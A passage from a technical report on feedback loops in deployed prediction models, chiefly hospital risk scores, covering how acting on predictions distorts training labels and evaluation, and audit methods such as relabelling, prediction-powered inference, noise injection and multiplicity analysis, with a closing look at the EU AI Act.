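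Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would die under its usual care. The hospital's model flags 250 patients, including 70 of those 100. If doctors take a flag to mean that a patient is beyond help, they may move all 250 to palliative care, and the 180 who would have survived could die. If doctors instead treat flagged patients urgently, they might save half of the 70.

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Palliative care | Urgent treatment |
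|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths recorded | 100 | 280 | 65 |
| Precision (flagged patients who die) | 28% | 100% | 14% |
| Recall (deaths that the model flagged) | 70% | 89% | 54% |

The model flags the same patients in all three columns. Its accuracy, measured against the hospital's records, appears highest in the column where it leads to 180 extra deaths and lowest in the column where it helps to save 35 lives.

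### Wrong predictions that come true

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated the palliative-care problem in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. In the simulation, if the model flags a patient who would have survived, that patient gets the label "died" with probability *p*. Every other patient keeps the correct label. Adam, Chang and colleagues set *p* to 1 in most tests, meaning doctors act on every wrong flag and the patient always dies.

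They used about 31,000 records from an intensive care unit in Boston to train and test models that predict death within 48 hours. The first model's training data came from patients treated between 1996 and 1998. For each later year up to 2019, the researchers altered the labels according to the rule, retrained the model and tested it on the following year's patients.

The models became worse at predicting who would really have died, because each one learned from labels that earlier models' mistakes had changed. A hospital could easily miss this. The wrong predictions match the labels they produced, so performance on the recorded labels can seem stable or even improve. A silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing its predictions to clinicians, can't reveal the problem either, because nobody acts on the predictions.

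A common way to set the threshold for flagging a patient is to choose the one with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. On the intensive-care data, this gave a false-positive rate of 19%, which would mean 171 of the 900 survivors in the example. Adam and colleagues instead considered only thresholds that met a minimum level of performance, and chose the one with the fewest false positives. Their rule gave a rate of 9%, or 81 survivors, and led to better average performance after 2002.

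More flexible models were more vulnerable to this feedback. With an initial false-positive rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight. At an initial rate of 10%, the choice of model made no clear difference. Without the feedback, the network outperformed logistic regression once it had enough data. Standard methods for preventing a network from memorising its training labels slowed the decline substantially.

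In the simulations, frequent updates did significantly more harm than occasional ones when the model trained on a moving window of recent data. When the researchers kept all the data, they found no significant difference. Keeping old records can dilute the errors in newer ones. Suppose the hospital has 5,000 correct records from before it used the model and 5,000 later ones, of which 10% are wrong. If it trains on everything, 5% of the training records are wrong, but if it trains on only the latest 5,000, 10% are wrong.

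Doctors don't follow every prediction, so *p* is usually below 1. The researchers compared a model with a 20% false-positive rate and a *p* of 0.5 with one with a 10% rate and a *p* of 1. Both would initially produce about 90 wrong labels among the 900 survivors, but the first deteriorated considerably less. When doctors overrule half the wrong flags at random, similar patients end up with a mixture of right and wrong labels. A higher threshold removes only the borderline mistakes, and the patients the model misjudges most confidently all still get the wrong label. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) found in an earlier simulation that the false-positive rate grew uncontrollably over repeated updates if clinicians trusted the model completely.

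The wrong labels are hard to find afterwards. The 2022 paper tested three ways of identifying them on data about people's incomes and credit. All three found random errors in the income data better than chance, but they were worse at finding errors that the model had caused. On the credit data, none of them did better than chance at finding the errors that the model had caused. Discarding the records of every new patient whom the model had flagged was crude, but it was the most effective remedy on the hospital data.

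These results come from simulations, but a similar loop may exist in the housing market. Adam and colleagues cite a study which found that price estimates on the property website Zillow amplified errors in house prices, particularly when the estimates were too high.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A prediction can also cause harm when it correctly describes past patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients because of its side effects. The centre decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

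Suppose the centre used to give everyone radiotherapy, and 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast tumours survived for six months. Under the new policy, patients with fast tumours get no radiotherapy, and 20 of the 100 survive. Patients with slow tumours still get radiotherapy, and 60 survive as before.

The total number of survivors falls from 100 to 80, but the model's AUC (how well it ranks survivors above patients who died, with ties counting as half) rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model looks better because the policy widened the gap between the two groups.

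Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under ordinary conditions. In their setting, the model uses one yes-or-no feature, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps every kind of patient and the hospital now gives it only to those with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUC can't fall. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the patients who lose the treatment are worse off.

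A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with actual rates, would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and now only 20% survive. But the check alone can't show whether a change is good or bad, since a model that prompts life-saving treatment also becomes miscalibrated. The researchers prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because using it hasn't changed any outcomes.

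### Right predictions that look wrong

When treatment works, a good model's warning can look like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

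In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated extra treatment of patients flagged by a published hospital model. The model's measured performance fell significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, although its predictions were as good as before. In another simulation, raising the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points made measured recall wrong by about 40% and measured precision by about 65%. A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon a model that was saving lives.

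A hospital that knows how well the treatment works can correct the figures by adding back the events the treatment prevented. In the urgent-treatment example, adding the 35 prevented deaths to the 35 recorded among flagged patients restores the correct precision of 28% and recall of 70%. Ansari and colleagues used this kind of correction to recover the true figures in simulations. In practice, the estimate of the treatment's effect may be wrong, for example if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the data.

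These outcomes can make an evaluation misleading, and retraining on them can make the model worse. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions and correctly identifies a drug as a risk. Suppose 30% of patients who take the drug have an emergency admission within a year, compared with 10% of similar patients who stop taking it.

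1. The first model gives patients on the drug a risk of 30%. Doctors see the score and take them off it, and only 10% have an emergency admission.
2. The hospital trains a second model on the drugs that patients were taking at the start of the year and on what happened to them afterwards. It gives patients on the drug a risk of 10%. If this model replaces the first, doctors see no reason to stop the drug, and admissions among the next year's patients return to 30%.

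A third model would then learn the 30% risk again, and the scores would keep alternating even though neither the doctors nor the training method had miscalculated the risk. The second model correctly describes patients whose doctors had seen the first model's warning, but the hospital has removed that warning.

The scores settle if doctors react less strongly. Suppose they adjust treatment gradually, so that each percentage point on the score lowers a patient's risk by half a point. Successive models then predict risks of 30%, 15%, 22.5% and 18.75%, and approach 20%. If each point lowered the risk by a full point or more, the scores would not settle. Liley and colleagues also show that a more accurate training method can produce a model that performs worse once doctors act on the scores, so a hospital may wrongly reject an improvement.

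One remedy they consider is to keep using the first score alongside the second. Doctors would stop the drug because of the 30% score, then use the 10% score as an estimate of the remaining risk. Both scores would then be correct. But repeating this process could require an unaffordable amount of treatment, and in some of the researchers' simulations the scores behaved chaotically.

The same problem can exist before a hospital has a model, because doctors already act on their own predictions. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes a high-risk patient who avoids kidney injury because a doctor gives extra fluids. The training data then links that patient's history to a healthy outcome, and testing the model on other records can't detect the error. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the paper also cites a study in which the treatment of pneumonia patients with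 asthma had distorted the records in this way.

HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports a larger simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems. After retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. The researchers also simulated introducing one model after another and using two at once. No updating method maintained performance in every situation.

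Models can interfere with each other because they often predict related events. If doctors prevent a kidney injury after one model's warning, they may also prevent a death that a second model had predicted. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that the simulated models, which predicted kidney injury and death, could impair each other's performance as well as their own.

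### What stability doesn't guarantee

The general theory of models that affect the data they predict is called performative prediction. Juan Perdomo and colleagues set it out in 2020. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data collected while it was in use produces the same model.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a simple version in which

average outcome = *s* + *β* × prediction

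Here *s* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and *β* is the strength of the feedback. Predictions are partly self-defeating when *β* is negative and partly self-fulfilling when it is positive. The stable prediction is *s*/(1 − *β*), and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point if *β* is between −1 and 1.

In the example with gradual treatment, *s* is 30% and *β* is −0.5, so the stable prediction is 30%/1.5, or 20%. If a higher score instead led doctors to treat less, and *β* were +0.5, the stable prediction would be 60%. Both models would match the recorded outcomes exactly, although the risk without any model is 30%.

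Hardt shows that a hospital could work out the feedback from three successive models. If their scores are 30%, 15% and 22.5%, the changes are −15 and +7.5 points. Dividing the second change by the first gives a *β* of −0.5, and 15% + 0.5 × 30% gives the original risk of 30%. This requires *s* and *β* to stay constant from one round to the next. If patients or treatments change between updates, the ratio no longer isolates the feedback.

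If positive feedback is too strong for ordinary retraining to converge, penalizing large predictions can make it converge. If the feedback is the same for every patient, the resulting scores are proportional to *s*, so they rank patients correctly. But if treatment affects some patients more than others, the ranking can be wrong even when the model is stable.

A stable model doesn't necessarily lead to good care. With gradual treatment, keeping the first model's score of 30% would hold admissions at 15%, compared with 20% under the stable model. The lower rate requires more treatment, and retraining doesn't weigh the extra treatment against the admissions it prevents. Liley and colleagues prove that the stable score generally doesn't minimise bad outcomes for a given budget. They note, however, that people are more likely to trust a model whose predictions don't keep changing.

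Stability doesn't guarantee the best predictions either. In this theory, a model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest prediction error on the data that results from its own use. A stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produced, but another model might have lower error on the data that its use would produce. Even an optimal model could be harmful, because one way to reduce prediction error is to make outcomes more predictable. If a hospital moved every patient flagged as likely to die into palliative care and they all died, the model's predictions for those patients would all be correct.

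### Retraining a system in use

The size of these effects depends on how often predictions change outcomes. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) measured this for CHARTwatch, an early-warning system that predicts which patients will deteriorate. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch on its medical wards in October 2020 and wanted to know whether to retrain it.

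The researchers surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. This suggests that simulations that assume doctors act on every prediction exaggerate the problem for a system like this one.

The researchers then simulated retraining. They assumed that the system flagged 70% of patients who would deteriorate, and that an alert saved 10%, 30% or 50% of those flagged. The 10% rate was closest to what they had observed on the wards. In the example hospital, the model flags 70 of the 100 patients who would die, so alerts would prevent 7 deaths at the 10% rate and 35 at the 50% rate. Each prevented death would add one misleading label to the hospital's next training set.

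For CHARTwatch, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. If each loss were just under 2%, five retrainings could lower the AUC by nearly 10%. This is more reassuring about a single update than about retraining every few months. The evidence is limited to one hospital, and the retraining was simulated. The 10% rate is based on 100 alerts and on judgments about what would have happened without them.

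Colacci and colleagues also tested removing every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, because the alert might have prevented the deterioration. They concluded that this may help reduce the bias, but it also discards many correct labels. If alerts prevented 7 deaths in the example hospital, 63 of the 250 flagged patients would still die. The hospital would remove the other 187 from the data, although 180 of them would have survived without an alert.

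This could create a new bias, because every flagged patient left in the new data would have died. A model trained only on that data could learn that any patient who resembles them is almost certain to die. Keeping records from before the system was introduced would reduce this risk, since they include similar patients who survived.

The method would also fail if acting on wrong predictions made them come true. In the palliative-care example, the misleading labels belong to flagged patients who died, and the hospital would keep all of those labels. Discarding the data from every flagged patient, as Adam and colleagues did, deals with both problems but leaves no new data about the patients with the highest predicted risk.

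All these corrections require the hospital to know which patients its predictions affected. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking these patients. A list of alerts would be enough to remove the flagged patients, but estimating how many events the alerts prevented would also require records of each patient's treatment.

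## Audits that can detect the drift

Drift is growing disagreement between a system's labels and reference labels over rounds of training. A held-out test set can't reveal it if the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, as with the payments company's rule about forwarding addresses.

A test set with correct labels can also fail if it leaves out the cases in dispute. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied models that predict whether comatose patients will recover after cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of the 2,676 patients, so nobody can know whether those patients would have recovered. The study handled the missing labels in ten plausible ways and trained a model on each version of the data.

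On patients with known outcomes, the ten models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927. But for 19.6% of the patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. Doctors often use 1% as the threshold for continuing treatment.

### Relabelling a random sample

The most direct audit is to have someone independent relabel a random sample of accounts. The relabellers shouldn't see the existing label or the model's score, since either could influence them. The sample must include both flagged and unflagged accounts, because any fraud the system missed is among the unflagged ones.

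If 10% of a system's labels are wrong, estimating that rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

*n* = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 864 cases.

Detecting a change takes more, because the estimates from both rounds are uncertain. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas for comparing two groups. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 13%) and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each round needs

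*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770 cases.

At 100 calls a day, the company would need almost 18 days of calls per round.

Running two versions of a classifier on the same relabelled cases greatly reduces the number of cases needed. Suppose the new version corrects the old version's errors on 2% of cases but introduces errors on another 5%, raising the error rate from 10% to 13%. Detecting that increase takes about 600 cases in total by the formula for paired data, because only the 7% of cases on which the versions differ affect the comparison. The company would still need a fresh sample to detect errors on new types of fraud.

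Missed cases of a rare class are harder to count. In the earlier example of 10,000 card transactions, the classifier missed 5 of 20 frauds. An audit of 864 unflagged transactions would probably find none of the 5. Auditors could then conclude with 95% confidence only that the classifier had missed no more than about 33 frauds. They can sample more heavily from accounts with higher scores and weight the results, as long as every account has some chance of selection.

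An average can also hide an error that follows a rule, such as the fraud team's mistake about forwarding addresses, so auditors should count the wrong labels and also check what they have in common. If the relabellers distrusted these addresses as much as the fraud team did, they would miss the errors.

### Combining reference labels with model labels

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of reference labels an auditor needs by also using the model's labels, which are plentiful. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method, which uses the reference labels to measure how the model's errors distort an estimate and then corrects for the distortion. A later version estimates an average as

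estimate = *Y*<sub>sample</sub> + *λ*(*F*<sub>pool</sub> − *F*<sub>sample</sub>)

Here *Y*<sub>sample</sub> is the average reference label in the sample. *F*<sub>pool</sub> and *F*<sub>sample</sub> are the average model labels in the large unlabelled pool and in the sample, and *λ* sets how much weight the model's labels get.

Suppose the classifier flags 12.5% of a million accounts. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 14%, and reference labels show that 11% are frauds. The sample has a larger share of suspicious-looking accounts than the full set, so 11% is probably too high. With *λ* at 0.62, the estimate is 11% + 0.62 × (12.5% − 14%), or about 10.1%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed *λ* the estimate is right on average, even if the classifier is biased.

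Chen and colleagues show that the number of reference labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly *R*², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the reference labels. If 10% of accounts are frauds, and the classifier catches 80% of them and clears 95% of genuine accounts, *R*² is 0.46. Estimating the fraud rate to within 2 percentage points then takes about 464 reference labels instead of 864.

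The reduction in cases is likely to be smaller when the aim is to estimate the error rate, because the auditor then needs something that predicts which labels are wrong. The auditor could use the classifier's confidence, but a classifier can be very confident about an error it has learned as a rule. If the predictor had an *R*² of 0.1, the 1,770 cases per round would fall only to about 1,590.

With very few reference labels, the method can do worse than ignoring the model, because the auditor must estimate *λ* from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that for normally distributed data the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.2 with 27 reference labels. It also shows that using the same labels to choose *λ* and calculate the estimate can make confidence intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to split the sample and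 use each half to choose *λ* for the other. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) develops a version for cases where the reference labels must also train the model.

### Random exploration and withheld predictions

Relabelling can't supply outcomes that never happened, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. A lender can learn this only by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If 40% would default, estimating that rate to within 10 points takes about 92 loans, and about 37 of those borrowers would default. The lender would lose money, and those borrowers would be left with debts they can't pay and damaged credit records.

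A hospital can withhold its predictions for randomly chosen patients to test whether the predictions change outcomes. In the earlier example, 10% of patients died under usual care and 6.5% died when doctors treated flagged patients urgently. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 970 patients in each group. Withholding predictions for one group of that size would lead to about 34 additional deaths.

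If doctors responded to the flags with palliative care instead, 28% of patients would die. The trial would then need about 70 patients in each group, and the roughly 13 extra deaths would be in the group with predictions. The main ethical justification for such a trial is that nobody knows beforehand which group will do better, so someone should check the results during the trial and stop it once the answer is clear.

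Withholding predictions can also be technically difficult. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) points out that other software may depend on a predictor, so it can be unclear what the whole system should do without its predictions.

Exploration is sometimes unacceptable. Schoeffer and colleagues found that patients with clear signs of a poor prognosis had almost no chance of staying on life support. No hospital could overrule families at random to find out whether such patients would recover. Exploration also doesn't improve a poor proxy. If a health system gave randomly chosen patients extra nursing but recorded only their costs, it still wouldn't know how ill they were.

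### Adding noise to predictions

Wager and colleagues leave the predictor running but add a small random amount to each prediction before anyone uses it. They then check whether this noise affects the model's next prediction for the same case. The noise can affect it only if there is feedback, because the noise is unrelated to everything else. Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's wouldn't be enough, since they are usually similar even without feedback.

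In the simplest version, raising a published score by 1 raises the next score by *β*. The auditor estimates *β* by fitting a line to the next scores against the added noise, with a standard error of about

*σ* / (*σ*<sub>ν</sub>√*n*)

where *n* is the number of predictions and *σ*<sub>ν</sub> is the standard deviation of the added noise. *σ* is the standard deviation of the natural variation in the next scores that the current scores don't explain.

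If *σ* is 0.5 and *σ*<sub>ν</sub> is 0.1, detecting a *β* of 0.05 with 80% power takes about 78,000 predictions. Doubling *σ*<sub>ν</sub> to 0.2 cuts this to about 20,000, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) warns that more noise also makes the published predictions worse. For scores in log-odds, adding 0.1 turns a probability of 50% into 52.5%. This would hardly matter in a list of search results, but it could change the treatment of a patient whose score was near a cut-off.

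Wager and colleagues ran a pilot study on about 100,000 records from a search engine's classifier. They used half to train the model and half to simulate feedback, using rules that raised certain features after a positive prediction. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, although the rules violated its assumption that feedback depends only on the published score. Because the researchers created the feedback themselves, the pilot doesn't show that the method can find an unknown loop in a working system.

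The method compares cases that received different amounts of noise, so it can't measure an effect that raises every score equally. It also assumes the model is fixed. If the feedback passes through retraining, as it does when fraud labels train the next classifier, independent noise on individual accounts would mostly average out in the training data, and the audit could miss the loop. Detecting feedback doesn't show whether it is harmful, since a warning that leads to successful treatment also lowers a patient's next score.

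### Retraining on different seeds

An auditor can also change some of the seed labels, retrain the classifier and count how many decisions change. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, ask which decisions could change if the model were trained on a different but equally plausible version of the data.

For linear regression, auditors can calculate exactly how flipping training labels would change a prediction without retraining, because each prediction is a weighted sum of those labels. The weights play the same role as seed influence in a graph. Suppose labels are +1 for fraud and −1 for genuine, and an account has a score of +0.3. The three fraud labels with the most influence on it have weights of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. Flipping a label changes the score by twice its weight, so flipping all three lowers the score by 0.32 to −0.02, which clears the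 account.

The table shows the share of test cases whose classification could change if a given share of the training labels were wrong.

| Training labels that may be wrong | Mortgage approval | Income over $50,000 | Handwritten 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 11.9% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 38.7% | 49.3% | 15.6% |
| 2% | 66.3% | 76.7% | 39.2% |
| 5% | 99.6% | 98.3% | 86.9% |

These are worst cases. The method chooses the most damaging set of wrong labels separately for each person, so the table doesn't show that one set of corrections could reverse half the income predictions.

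The results also depend on which labels the auditor doubts, so an auditor who thinks that employers overpay one group will get a different answer from one who thinks that they underpay another. When any 12% of the labels in the income data could be wrong, every prediction could change. When only high-income labels for White people could be wrong, more than 60% of predictions would stay the same. When only low-income labels for Black people could be wrong, over 95% would stay the same, mainly because Black people made up less than 2% of the data.

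Other studies disagree about how much worst cases matter. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) found that a developer could reverse the decision for any person in its validation data, with one exception, while barely changing the model's measured performance. But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concluded that disagreement between equally good models may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests.

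*Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) instead measures typical changes. The method trains a model, draws new labels at random from its predicted probabilities and retrains on them, repeating this many times to measure how much each person's prediction varies. A developer could then collect more labels for the people whose predictions vary most, or refuse to make automatic decisions about them. But the new labels depend on the model's own probabilities, so if a classifier had mistakenly learned that 64% of accounts with forwarding addresses were frauds, the new labels would repeat that mistake.

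For contested seeds, a better test is to have another party relabel them and then retrain the classifier. If an outside team relabelled the company's seeds without treating forwarding addresses as suspicious, the retrained classifier could clear all 100,000 accounts in the pool that use them. This would show how much the classifier's results depend on the disputed labels, but not which team's labels are correct.

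Any such count needs a baseline, because retraining on the same labels can also change decisions. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research in which random variation in training caused substantial differences in measures of group fairness. If relabelling changes 4% of decisions and retraining on the old labels changes 3%, most of the apparent effect of relabelling could be due to chance.

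### Testing whether positives were labelled at random

With positive-unlabeled data, an auditor can test the assumption that every true positive had the same chance of receiving a label. If the assumption holds, the labelled positives should look like a random sample of all positives. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a test based on this idea that requires the class prior but no new labels.

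Take the earlier example of 2,000 people, of whom 200 are ill and 60 have a diagnosis.

1. The hospital trains a classifier to predict who has a diagnosis. It adds the 140 undiagnosed people with the highest scores to the 60 diagnosed patients, as an estimate of everyone who is ill.
2. It gives each of these 200 people a 30% chance of an artificial "diagnosis" and measures how much the selected people differ from the whole 200. It repeats this 300 times.
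3. It compares the real 60 with the 200 in the same way. If fewer than 5% of the artificial selections differ by as much, it rejects the assumption.

The researchers tried four measures of difference on seven real datasets. Two kept the false alarm rate within the 5% limit on all seven. When labelling depended mildly on a single feature, the one they recommend, based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, detected the problem in 24% of trials on one dataset and in all trials on another. A passed test therefore doesn't prove that a hospital's doctors diagnose every group equally well.

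Overestimating the class prior often caused too many false alarms, because the estimated set of positives then included too many negatives. The first step can also go wrong if the illness is hard to recognise from the records. The highest-scoring undiagnosed people might then come mostly from the group that doctors already diagnose more often, which would distort the comparison.

### Records of origin and detectors

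A record of where each label came from makes most other audits easier. For every label, the company could store who or what assigned it, when, which version of the model was in use, and whether the analyst saw the model's score before labeling. It could then exclude model-made labels from a test set, or calculate the share of labels made by humans, which is needed to apply Taori and Hashimoto's bound on bias growth.

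Records of model updates matter too. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor may have no way to find out why the two differ.

When the records are missing, a developer can try to detect model-written material from its content. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a collection of text as a whole on three features: the variety of its vocabulary, how many rare phrases it contains, and how much its predictability varies across three small language models. The final score measures how far the collection is from a sample of human text.

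Some human writing is naturally repetitive, so the method can raise false alarms. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean documents, it flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic ones. Setting the threshold with a separate set of clean documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% in all six fields tested. However, most of these test documents came from templates rather than real legal or medical files.

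The evidence for the detector is still weak. In a small test on artificial contamination, vocabulary alone ranked collections slightly better than the combined score did. Myakala and colleagues haven't yet tested the detector on text from models trained on other models' output. The full method is also slow. Without a graphics processor, it needs roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours of processor time per billion tokens.

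Even a perfect text detector couldn't identify most model-made labels. The word "fraud" in a database looks the same whether an analyst or a classifier put it there, so the company has to record the source when it creates the label.

### When the label itself is disputed

All comparisons with reference labels assume somebody can supply the right answer. If competent people disagree about what counts as fraud, comparing the classifier with a single panel's labels only shows how far it is from that panel's opinion. An auditor can instead recruit panels that represent the different sides, have each one label the same random sample, and report the full range of results.

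Suppose three panels audit the payments company's classifier in its first and fourth rounds.

| Reference panel | Error rate, round 1 | Error rate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud analysts | 8% | 5% |
| Outside investigators | 10% | 13% |
| Customer advocates | 14% | 20% |

The company should report that the error rate used to range from 8% to 14% across the three panels and now ranges from 5% to 20%. An average of the three would rise only from 10.7% to 12.7% and hide the classifier's move towards the analysts' view. If the rate had risen on all three panels, the company would have evidence of drift without having to settle the dispute. With fresh samples of 1,770 cases, the three panels would have to supply 5,310 labels per round.

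Schoeffer and colleagues had an unusually good panel of 38 leading experts, who estimated the chance that patients would have recovered if doctors had continued life support. The study used cases with three independent ratings. A model trained on the most optimistic rating for each patient gave only 0.6% of the patients taken off life support a recovery chance of 1% or less, compared with 52.0% for a model that assumed doctors had been right to withdraw treatment.

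Adjusting the models' probabilities wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the models also ranked patients differently. For 74 patients, at least one model ranked their chance of recovery in the bottom third while another ranked it in the top third. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest instead predicting something observable that would still help doctors. If a developer can't do this, the choice of panels is part of the dispute, and the audit report should explain who chose them and why.

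### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has the most directly relevant rules. It requires developers of high-risk systems that learn from data to manage where the data comes from, how they label it and what they assume it measures. They must also examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The data must be as free of errors as possible for its intended purpose.

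Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the developer must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect future inputs. It is less clear whether this covers a system that stays fixed between occasional rounds of retraining, but Article 10 would still apply to the data for each round. Neither article prescribes a sample size or requires reference labels from an outside party.

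These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The data-governance duties didn't change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the reforms more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly bought time.

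The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, university admissions and some police work. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the payments company's classifier would probably be exempt from both articles.
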